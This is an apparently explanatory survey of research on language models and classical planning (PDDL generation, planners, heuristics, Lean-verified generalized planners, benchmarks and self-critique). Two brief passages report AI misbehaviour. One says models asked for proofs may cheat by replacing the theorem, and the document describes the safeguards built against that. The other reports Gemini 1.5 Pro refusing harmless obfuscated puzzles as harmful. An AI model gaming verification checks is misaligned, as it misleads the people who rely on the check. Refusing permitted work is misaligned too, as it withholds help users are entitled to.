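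| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers and climbing them) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

GPT-4 solved 24 of the 140 problems on its own and 97 with the planner. Without the example problem file, the combined system solved none.

Most of the failures came from mistakes in the problem file. In Floortile, for example, GPT-4 left out connections between tiles, which made the problem unsolvable. The user at least notices this kind of mistake, because the planner returns no plan. If GPT-4 misstates a problem but leaves it solvable, the planner returns a correct plan for the misstated problem.

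A planner can also minimise a cost if the problem file states one. In a demonstration, a home robot with one gripper had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. GPT-4 wrote the distances between places into the problem file, and the planner found a plan with a cost of 22. In that plan, the robot set the bottle down on the way, threw away the can, and picked the bottle up again. GPT-4's own plan, with a cost of 31, delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can.

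### A domain file drafted by the model

LLM+P still needs an expert to write the domain file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 draft this file and people correct it. The study, which Kambhampati worked on, came out before his group's position paper on LLM-Modulo.

The method starts from a list of things a robot can do, each with a short English description. GPT-4 writes the PDDL for one action at a time. Each prompt contains a description of the domain, two example actions from Blocksworld, and the predicates GPT-4 has defined so far, each explained in English. After the last action, GPT-4 goes through the whole list again, because a predicate it invented for one action may reveal a missing precondition in another. For example, it may not account for closed cupboards until it has written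 the action for opening one.

VAL then catches basic syntax errors, and users catch factual ones, such as a missing effect. Users don't need to know PDDL because GPT-4 translates each action into English, they explain in English what is wrong, and GPT-4 changes the PDDL.

GPT-4 drafted 41 actions in three domains this way. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors, 53 of them in a household domain with 22 actions. Only three were syntax errors, and GPT-4 corrected the other 56 after 59 messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo's drafts contained over 350 errors. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to correct GPT-4's errors, it did not fix them all and sometimes added new ones.

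One of GPT-4's mistakes was to omit the requirement that an object have nothing on top of it when the robot picks it up. A Blocksworld domain without "clear ?x" has the same gap, and VAL would not detect it.

The researchers then used the corrected domain files for 27 household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks.

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan, with up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
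| GPT-4 writes the goal, and Fast Downward finds the plan | 95% | 100% |

These experiments compare the planner directly with a loop like LLM-Modulo, using the same model and tasks, and the planner did much better. GPT-4 often ignored VAL's feedback and repeated the same plan. But the translation was easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers supplied the initial states and GPT-4 only had to translate the goals. Mistakes in those goals caused all the planner's failures. The experiments also date from May 2023, and a newer model would propose better plans in the loop.

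### Files that the model repairs by itself: PDDLCoder

More recent systems try to remove the human corrector. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes and repairs both files much as a coding agent writes and repairs software. It receives English descriptions of the domain and the problem, and the domain description names the actions. A separate list gives only the parameters an action needs for the final test. The agent has to work out the predicates, preconditions and effects itself.

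The agent has up to 50 steps, and in each one it chooses a tool, sees the result and decides what to do next. It can create, read and edit the files. The system checks each edit with VAL's parser and rejects it if there is a syntax error. The agent can also run Fast Downward's translator, which converts PDDL into the planner's internal form and is stricter than VAL's parser.

Once the files pass these checks, the agent can call the planner, Fast Downward. It runs with the lama-first setting, which returns the first plan it finds rather than looking for the shortest. Each run can use up to 4 GB of memory and one minute.

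If the planner finds the problem unsolvable, the agent receives a short diagnosis, including how many facts and actions are reachable from the initial state, how many actions the planner removed because their preconditions or effects were impossible, and whether the goal can be satisfied. For example, if the agent wrote a Blocksworld domain in which put-down did not add "handempty", the hand could never pick up a after putting c down. The diagnosis would show that the goal was unreachable, even though the syntax was correct. If the planner runs out of time or memory, the agent is told only that the planner ran out.

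PDDL files with a mistake in them can still produce a plan, so a language model that Laule and colleagues call the PlanAgent also checks the plan for steps that make no sense. It reads the plan and the English descriptions, but not the PDDL. In one test domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the agent writing the PDDL often left out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another one. The PlanAgent can detect this mistake from the plan and tell the agent to correct the PDDL.

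The final test runs the plan in a simulator the agent has never had access to. Laule and colleagues used 106 problems from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps, and gave every method the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

| Method | Problems solved | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 (89.6%) | 32,809 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system that writes PDDL in fixed stages | 48 (45.3%) | 44,023 |
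| VML_PDDL, which picks the best of several drafts and refines it | 37 (34.9%) | 123,072 |
| Model writes the plan after step-by-step reasoning | 79 (74.5%) | 7,410 |
| Model writes the plan, then checks and revises it | 74 (69.8%) | 22,759 |

PDDLCoder solved about twice as many problems as the older PDDL-writing systems, but only 16 more than the model solved by writing plans directly. Most of this difference came from Satellite, a domain about scheduling observations, where PDDLCoder solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. Direct planning solved one more of the ring problems than PDDLCoder did. It failed on problems with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

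Laule and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With only the tools for writing and editing files, the agent solved 68 problems. Adding the syntax checks and the planner raised this to 73, still below direct planning, and adding the PlanAgent raised it to 95. Most of the improvement therefore came from a language model's judgement of the finished plans. When the system had to use the same tools in a fixed sequence, it solved only 60.

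The results depend heavily on the model. Gemma 4 31b solved 65 problems with PDDLCoder, gpt-oss-120b solved 56, and Llama 4 Scout solved none because it rarely wrote valid PDDL. Laule and colleagues ran each setting only once and adapted the rival systems themselves, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

### What the planner guarantees

Any plan that a sound planner returns is valid for the domain and problem files it was given. Anyone who doubts the planner can run VAL on the plan. If the planner is complete and searches every reachable state without finding a plan, no plan exists for those files. If it hits a time or memory limit before finding a plan, whether one exists remains unknown.

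A valid plan doesn't show that the files describe what the user asked for. In PDDLCoder's test, the agent wrote pairs of files that led to plans for 104 of the 106 problems. Each plan was valid for its pair of files, but nine failed in the simulator.

Some of the nine may instead have failed because PDDLCoder uses a language model to convert the plan into the simulator's format. In a separate test, this step spoiled about 2% of correct plans. LLM+P has a similar weakness because GPT-4 translates the final plan into English, and the guarantee covers only the PDDL version.

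The designs differ in how much of the PDDL a person has written or checked. In LLM+P, an expert wrote the domain file, so only the problem file can misstate the request. In Guan and colleagues' system, people corrected the domain file. In PDDLCoder, no person has checked either file.

### Writing a search heuristic

A language model can also help a planner without writing any PDDL. Most planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search, for example, always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. General heuristics work in any domain, but a heuristic written for a particular domain can be much better.

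Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write such heuristics in Python. The prompt contained the domain file, two example problems, some of the planner's code, and heuristics for two other domains. They sent the same prompt 25 times, tested every heuristic on a set of training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then ran without the language model.

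The heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block named in the goal that is in the wrong place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the earlier example, where c sits on a and the goal is to have a on b, the estimate starts at 3. The hand can unstack c or pick up b. Unstacking c lowers the estimate to 1, and picking up b doesn't lower it, so the search tries unstacking c first.

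The shortest plan has four steps, so the estimate is inexact, but the planner doesn't need an exact one. The planner still applies the actions and tests the goal itself, so a bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make the planner accept an invalid plan. The planner can miss a plan if the heuristic marks a solvable state as hopeless and the planner discards that state, so the prompt includes a reminder to give solvable states finite values.

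Corrêa and colleagues tested the heuristics on 720 problems from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test. A simple planner written in Python solved 373 problems with R1's heuristics and 243 with FF, a standard general heuristic. Fast Downward, which is written in the much faster language C++, solved 324 with its best general heuristic. The strongest heuristics from conventional machine learning solved 371.

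R1's advantage varied by domain. It solved 70 problems in Spanner, where every general heuristic solved 30, but only 4 in Floortile, where FF solved 10. The comparison used only greedy search, without the improvements that full planners add.

The 25 heuristics for a domain cost about $0.77 to generate with R1, and solving more problems in the same domain adds no model cost.

### Writing a program that needs no search

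Some domains have a simple strategy that solves every problem. In Spanner, a man walks down a one-way corridor to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Each spanner works only once, so he should pick up every spanner on the way and use a different one for each nut. A generalized planner is a program that uses such a strategy to produce a plan for any problem in the domain.

Tom Silver and colleagues had GPT-4 write these programs in Python. It first described a strategy in English and then turned it into code, which they ran on training problems. If VAL rejected a plan, GPT-4 received the error and tried again. This worked well in five of seven domains, but if the strategy was wrong, correcting the code didn't help much.

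In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) therefore tested the strategy before writing any code. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, which is English laid out like a program. A computer can't run pseudocode, so a model follows it step by step to write plans for a few problems, and VAL checks the plans. One strategy for Logistics left out the step of unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto an aeroplane. VAL rejected the resulting plan, and the model found and added the missing step.

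With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best model tested, the programs solved an average of 82% of the test problems across 17 domains. In 14 of the domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test problem.

Even a perfect test score leaves open whether the program works on every problem. Stein and colleagues checked this by hand for the programs with perfect scores. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, automated this check with Lean, a programming language in which one can also write mathematical proofs and have a small trusted program, the kernel, confirm them. A converter without any language model in it translates the PDDL domain into Lean. GPT-5.6-Sol then writes both the planner and a proof of the following theorem:

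for every initial state s and goal g that meet the domain constraints, solve(s, g) is a plan whose actions can be carried out in order from s and which reaches g

The user has to supply the domain constraints, because PDDL has no way to state which problems are valid in a domain. In Spanner, these constraints include having at least as many spanners as nuts and no loops in the corridor. In Blocksworld, they would rule out a state in which block a is on block b and b is on a.

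A language model asked for a proof may try to cheat, for instance by replacing the theorem with an easier one. The system therefore checks that the theorem matches the required one word for word, that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms, and that the code doesn't redefine any notation. It then rebuilds everything from scratch and checks it again.

GPT-5.6-Sol produced a planner with a valid proof in 12 of 13 domains. Earlier automatic proofs had covered only very simple cases, such as Logistics with a single vehicle. A planner with a valid proof is sound and complete for every problem that meets the constraints, however large, but the proof does not apply to other problems.

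### The case for building solvers ahead of time

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that all these systems belong to the same trend, and that the trend is good. They think language models should help build planners but should not be involved when the planners run.

They object in particular to systems that call a language model during the search, for example to list the possible next actions in each state. A search may visit millions of states, and calling a model for each one takes far too long. Researchers who build such systems therefore limit the number of states visited, so the search may miss plans that exist. The model calls also have to be repeated for each new problem. If the model instead writes code that lists the next actions, people can test the code once and reuse it with little computation.

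This argument is strongest when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly, as in a warehouse or a delivery company. Someone who needs a single plan for an unusual task gains little from a reusable planner and may lack training problems to test it on.

The following table compares the designs. The last column assumes that the task has a solution.

| Design | Use of the language model | What people provide | Why it might not find a plan |
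|---|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | Each problem | Domain file and one example | Wrong problem file, or planner out of time |
| Model-drafted domain | Once per domain, then for each goal | Action descriptions and corrections | Wrong goal or uncorrected error, or planner out of time |
| PDDLCoder | Up to 50 steps per problem | English descriptions | Wrong files, or planner over its limits |
| Search heuristic | Once per domain | Domain file and training problems | Search out of time, or solvable states discarded |
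| Generalized planner | Once per domain | Domain file and debugging problems | A case that the tests missed |
| Generalized planner with proof | Once per domain | Domain file, constraints and debugging problems | None for problems that meet the constraints |

The last three designs start from a PDDL domain file, which a person or another language model has to write. A generalized planner also needs a domain that a simple strategy can solve. Corrêa and colleagues give Sokoban as a domain with no such strategy, where a search heuristic is more useful.

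### Requests that PDDL cannot easily express

The main objection, which Kambhampati's group also raises, is that a planner accepts only what its input language can state. Guan and colleagues ran into this problem when some of their household tasks called for things in a certain order, which the predicates in the domain file could not express. GPT-4's own plans all followed the requested order, though some could not be carried out. The planner's plans also sometimes included odd steps that nobody had forbidden, such as leaving a knife on a toaster.

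PDDL can handle many of these requests with some extra work. If the user wants a fork before a plate, one can add a fact "fork delivered" that becomes true when the robot delivers the fork, and require that fact to be true before the robot delivers the plate. Later versions of PDDL can state such orderings directly, and can also express numbers, durations and preferences. An agent like PDDLCoder could in principle add whatever a request needs and use the errors the planner reports to correct its work.

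So far the evidence for this view is mostly about simple PDDL. *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu) compared three ways of writing domain files, using nine models and about 100 domains. With the best method, 65% of the files were free of detectable errors on the first attempt and 93% after up to three corrections. Clearer error messages helped. But unless the prompt explicitly asked for them, the models did not use more advanced features, such as effects that apply to all objects or only under some condition. PDDLCoder's benchmark includes conditional effects, but not durations or uncertain outcomes.

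Describing the task in an ordinary programming language can also widen the range of problems a planner can handle. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) uses Rust and combines heuristics from a language model with a sound search. Its tests include problems that are hard to write in PDDL, and its method often matches the best planners for numeric problems.

Some tasks don't fit any of these because the necessary information isn't available in advance. Katz and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to send a payment to all of a user's friends through an app. The agent has to query the app to find out how many friends there are, and it may need to see the reply to find out whether a payment is possible. Classical PDDL needs a fixed list of objects and a known initial state. Katz and colleagues think programs are more promising here, since a program can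 look something up, loop over the results and then select an action. But VAL can't check such a program in advance, because the sequence of actions depends on replies the agent hasn't received yet.

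## The view that frontier models can now plan on their own

LLM-Modulo and the systems that leave the search to a planner are both based on the finding that language models plan badly by themselves. That was true of the models Kambhampati's group tested up to the summer of 2024. Frontier models, the strongest available at a given time, have since matched good conventional planners on at least one hard set of problems. Some researchers therefore think a model can now plan alone, with a validator only to confirm the result.

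### PlanBench and GPT-4

Much of the early evidence comes from *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark that Kambhampati's group built soon after the release of GPT-3. Its prompts state planning problems in English. The Blocksworld prompt lists the four actions and then the rules, for example that the hand can pick up only one block at a time and must be empty to do so. The model therefore has the same information as a planner.

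Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 solved an average of about 12% of problems across all the domains they tested, well below the third it solved in ordinary Blocksworld. Names made of random characters lowered its score even more than misleading names such as "attack". With random names, it solved 2% of the Blocksworld problems when the prompt included a worked example and none of the 600 when it didn't.

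When the researchers gave GPT-4 a worked example that spelled out the state before and after every action, its Blocksworld score rose only to 35.6%. GPT-4 did worse with prompts in PDDL, solving only 106 of 600 problems without an example, compared with 210 in English. Even after training on Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved only about 20%.

Newer models of the same kind improved on ordinary Blocksworld but not on the obfuscated version, which uses misleading names. Llama 3.1 405B, the best non-reasoning model that Valmeekam and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems. No non-reasoning model reached 5% on the obfuscated ones. For those, Gemini 1.5 Pro produced only refusals, which stated that a response would be harmful.

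### o1 and unsolvable problems

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do much better. In a preliminary evaluation, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called o1-preview's results "a quantum improvement" but still far from saturating PlanBench. (LRM stands for large reasoning model.) A fuller follow-up study gives these scores for prompts without worked examples.

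| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Blocksworld, random names | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 94% | not tested |
| Logistics, random names | 52% | not tested |

The prompts with random names also gave the problem in PDDL, so the change of format may explain part of the drop from 52.8% to 37.3%. Separately, o1-preview was weak on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of the Blocksworld problems that need 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28.

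Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding a goal condition that contradicted the rest, such as b on a when the goal already had a on b. o1-preview correctly identified 27 of the 100 as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without an explanation for 19, and a full plan that could not work for the other 54. Earlier models had almost never labelled a problem unsolvable.

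With random names, o1-preview correctly called 16 of 100 unsolvable problems impossible, but it also called 69 of 600 solvable ones (11.5%) impossible. It was therefore usually wrong when it called a problem impossible in this test, though that ratio depends on the mix of solvable and unsolvable problems. With ordinary names, it never called a solvable problem impossible.

The full version of o1 had a similar problem. Goebel and Zips found in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) that it sometimes concluded no solution existed and returned no plan. Fast Downward solved 91 of the 93 problems in their test.

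### Frontier models on competition problems

PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

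Each model received the domain and problem files in PDDL. The prompt also contained a checklist of common mistakes and one solved problem from each of two other domains. The models could not use tools, so they could not run a planner or a search program of their own. Each had one attempt per problem, and the problem counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

The researchers compared the models with three conventional planners, giving each planner 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is the usual baseline in studies of language models. DecStar won a track of the 2023 competition, and Scorpion Maidu won the satisficing track, where any valid plan is acceptable. The table shows coverage, the number of problems for which each system found a valid plan.

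| Domain (45 problems each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 |
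| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved the most problems of any system, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Each model family improved quickly. Of the 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 233.

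These results are good evidence that frontier models can plan, because the problems were new and large, and VAL checked every plan. They are weaker evidence that Gemini plans better than Scorpion Maidu. The difference is 11 problems out of 360, and with one attempt per problem, some of that could be luck.

### Where planners still lead

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved a combined 36 more problems than Scorpion Maidu. It solved 25 fewer across the other six domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, a model that finds the simple strategy only has to write it out, while a planner with a general heuristic may search for a long time.

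The planners solved more problems than Gemini in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and at least two more in Transport. The Miconic result is the most surprising, because the lift can deliver the passengers one at a time. All three planners solved all 45 Miconic problems, and Gemini missed nine. Plan length is a likely reason, because Miconic has up to 470 passengers, LAMA's longest plan there had 1,438 steps, and a mistake with one passenger makes the plan fail. But length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini did better than the planners in Blocksworld, where plans can also exceed 1,000 steps.

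Different planners are good at different domains, and someone with a problem to solve can run several. The best planner's results in each domain add up to 253 solved problems, so the three planners together would have solved at least that many, more than Gemini did alone. The comparison also leaves out planners that use a heuristic written for the domain, and the same three researchers had shown earlier that language models can write good heuristics of this kind.

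### Frontier models with the names removed

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every action, predicate and object name with a random string, which does not affect the planners, and reran the whole test.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
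| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Every model still does better with meaningful names, but the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, depends on them least. Without them, it solved more problems than LAMA or DecStar and only three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. GPT-4, tested earlier without meaningful names and on far smaller problems, produced almost no valid plans.

One objection is that a model may still recognise a disguised domain, and Gemini's reasoning text shows that this happens. Gemini often identified Sokoban, for example, from its structure alone, because objects moved on a grid and one thing pushed another. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport in this way, and may then have used what it had learned about them in training. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

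With random names in place of ordinary ones, Gemini solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recalling a familiar domain were the main reason for its score, it should have lost many more problems in the domains it didn't recognise. In Transport it solved four more problems with random names than with ordinary ones, which gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance.

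### Plan length and cost

Several of the models' valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. The test accepted any valid plan, and the plans were not always efficient. In Blocksworld, Gemini often began by putting every block on the table, which can add unnecessary moves. Corrêa and colleagues think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the user needs the shortest plan.

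Planners also need far fewer computing resources. When they solved a problem, they typically did so in seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

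This cost matters because the models received the same PDDL files as the planners, and anyone who has those files can try a planner first. A model that plans alone would be most useful to someone who has only an English description, or an incomplete one. Corrêa and colleagues call this flexibility a strength of language models, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Temporal constraints

Other recent work does test English descriptions and finds the models much weaker. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *LEXICON*, built a benchmark, LexiCon, in which a plan has to respect conditions along the way as well as reach the goal. It uses five kinds of constraint from PDDL3, a later version of PDDL:

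- a condition holds in every state;
- it holds in at least one state;
- it holds during at most one unbroken stretch of the plan;
- if it ever holds, another condition has held earlier;
- if it ever holds, another condition holds then or later.

In one problem, an agent in a building has to reach a red ball, which takes four actions without the constraints. The constraints are that the green door stays locked, that the agent visits room 1, and that a purple box is in room 3 during that visit or later. With them, the shortest plan has 14 actions, because the agent has to take a longer route and carry the box.

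The generator makes such problems by first finding a shortest plan for the unconstrained version. It then adds constraints that this plan would break, while keeping the problem solvable. A compiler turns the constrained problem into an equivalent one without constraints, so that an ordinary planner can find the length of the shortest plan and an ordinary validator can check the model's answer.

The models had to find a shortest plan. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 did this for 76% of problems with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse with more constraints. With ten constraints, most models usually failed to find a valid plan of any length.

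Mantenoglou and colleagues describe some of the mistakes in the red ball problem. o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, Claude tried to put the box down where there was a door, and R1 didn't account for the box at all. R1 did some backtracking and looking ahead in its reasoning text, but it mostly found one plan and then tried to shorten it, which doesn't guarantee a shortest plan.

Part of the decline comes from plan length, because each added constraint tends to make the shortest plan longer. The verifier also replaced any action written in the wrong format with the most similarly spelled PDDL action. It did this in 96% of Claude's plans for Sokoban with ten constraints, so the plans it checked there were not exactly the ones Claude wrote.

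### Two planning abilities

Mixed results like these may mean that planning is more than one skill. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested this with ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about PDDL problems. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what state an action will produce. Others concern everything that could happen later, such as whether a fact can ever become true. These include questions about landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point.

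They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, a model has one ability θ, a question has one difficulty b, and

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − b)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when ability equals difficulty. If a question needs two abilities at once, the formula becomes

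probability of a correct answer = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with factors of 0.9 and 0.1 answers correctly only 9% of the time.

The two-ability formula fitted best after Huang and colleagues accounted for its extra parameters. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers they had held back, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability formula. The improvement is small, and the better argument for two abilities is that they respond differently to scale. Operational reasoning, the researchers' term for the ability that covers single steps, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. Structural enumeration, which covers what is reachable, stayed flat.

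Qwen3.5-27B, for example, correctly predicted the state after an action 76.2% of the time, but correctly answered only 6.9% of questions about which actions are reachable. On questions about reachable facts, it scored 56.9%, which rose to 70.0% when the researchers put a complete list of what was reachable into the prompt. When it had to write a program to compute the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because its program described the problem wrongly. In the 325 cases across the whole benchmark where its program produced a correct list, it answered every question correctly.

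This is consistent with the results on competition problems. The largest models in the analysis have 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, might behave differently. A model can also write a valid plan without knowing everything that is reachable, for example by putting all the blocks on the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 problems in Sokoban, which has no comparable shortcut.

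### Why the studies disagree

Debnath and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, for their experiment with renamed Blocksworld predicates. It attempted 40 small problems, and its answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning. Gemini sometimes used more than 30 times that many tokens.

The fall from 67.5% to 40.0% is a change from 27 valid plans to 16 on only 40 problems, and the 95% confidence intervals, 52.0–79.9% and 26.3–55.4%, overlap slightly. The relative loss of about 41% is the same as DeepSeek R1's on the competition problems and seven times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The experiment confirms that names affect how well some models plan, but it provides little evidence about the newest ones.

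The table sets out the main differences between the tests.

| Strongest models tested | Problems | Prompt | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld with 3–5 blocks, Logistics | English or PDDL | Any valid plan |
| o1-preview | The same, plus Blocksworld with up to 20 blocks | English or PDDL | Any valid plan |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 | Eight competition domains, up to 477 blocks | PDDL, with two solved examples and a checklist | Any valid plan |
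| Qwen 2.5-72B | Blocksworld with up to 8 blocks | PDDL, no examples, short answers | Any valid plan |
| GPT-5, o3 | Five domains with 1–10 constraints | English | A shortest plan, with other valid plans counted separately |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Questions about PDDL problems | Solved examples | A correct answer |

Most of the disagreement comes from testing different models. On the same small Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 solved about a third and o1-preview solved nearly all. Problem size also matters, since o1-preview failed on most of the longer problems.

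GPT-5 did well on the competition problems and poorly on heavily constrained ones, so the difference in its results must come from the task. LexiCon required the shortest plan, added conditions on every state, and described everything in English. No experiment has varied these three features one at a time, so it is unclear which one lowers performance most.

### Why a validator is still needed

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems and produced no valid plan for the other 115. A user notices when a model returns nothing, but an invalid plan looks much like a valid one. Test results can be used to estimate how often a model will fail, but not to identify which of its plans are invalid.

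Longer plans are more likely to contain a mistake. As a simplification, suppose a model gets each step right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. A plan of n steps then has no mistakes with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 82% for 200 steps and 18% for 1,729 steps. Few people would find one unmet precondition by reading a plan that long, whereas VAL checks every step.

A model's own assurance that its plan is correct is not a substitute for an external validator. Goebel and Zips required nine models to justify every action and confirm that it was correct. The two best, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, still solved only 63.4% of the problems, and only about half of the actions in Claude's plans were executable. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen models judge whether given answers to planning questions were valid, the models were right only half the time. A simple classifier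 that used the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time.

A validator also makes failures matter less, because when it rejects a plan, the user can send the problem to another system. The best results in each domain, from Gemini or one of the three planners, add up to 282 of the 360 problems solved. Someone who ran all four systems on every problem and kept only the plans VAL accepted would therefore have solved at least that many, without accepting any invalid plans.

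When a model answers that no plan exists, as o1-preview did for 69 solvable problems, VAL has no plan to check. To test that answer, the user needs either a certificate of unsolvability or a planner that searches every reachable state.

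## Whether a model can check its own plans, and whether feedback helps it repair them

When no validator is available, researchers can ask the language model to check its own plans. In a self-critique loop, the model writes a plan, judges it in a separate prompt, and tries again if it finds a fault. Many researchers expected these loops to work well because checking a plan is much easier than finding one.

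Kambhampati's group doubted that a language model can check its own plans. Checking a plan is easier than writing one for a program that follows the rules step by step, but for a model that reconstructs likely text from its training data, a correct verdict may be no easier to produce than a correct plan. The group tested whether a model can tell valid plans from invalid ones, and whether it writes a better plan after being told what was wrong with the last one.

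### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, gave GPT-4 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan and was then prompted to say whether it was valid and, if not, why. This repeated until GPT-4 approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. According to VAL, 55 of the final plans were valid, compared with 40 when GPT-4 made one attempt per problem and 88 when VAL replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

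In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) extended the experiment to obfuscated Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They also varied the feedback GPT-4 received from a sound verifier, which reported only that the answer was wrong, only the first error, or every error. In another test, they gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, without mentioning earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

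The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved in each task. The loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

| | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| Self-critique | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound verifier, yes or no | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Sound verifier, first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| Sound verifier, all errors | 83 | 6 | 34 | not tested |
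| 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
| 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that self-critique makes results worse in almost all of these tasks. Scores fell in three of the four, but only the drop in graph colouring was large. The other two drops, of four and two problems out of 100, could be due to chance. In ordinary Blocksworld, self-critique improved the score.

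In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, typically because it misidentified two points of the same colour as connected by a line. In obfuscated Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. It therefore discarded most of its correct answers and went on to write worse ones.

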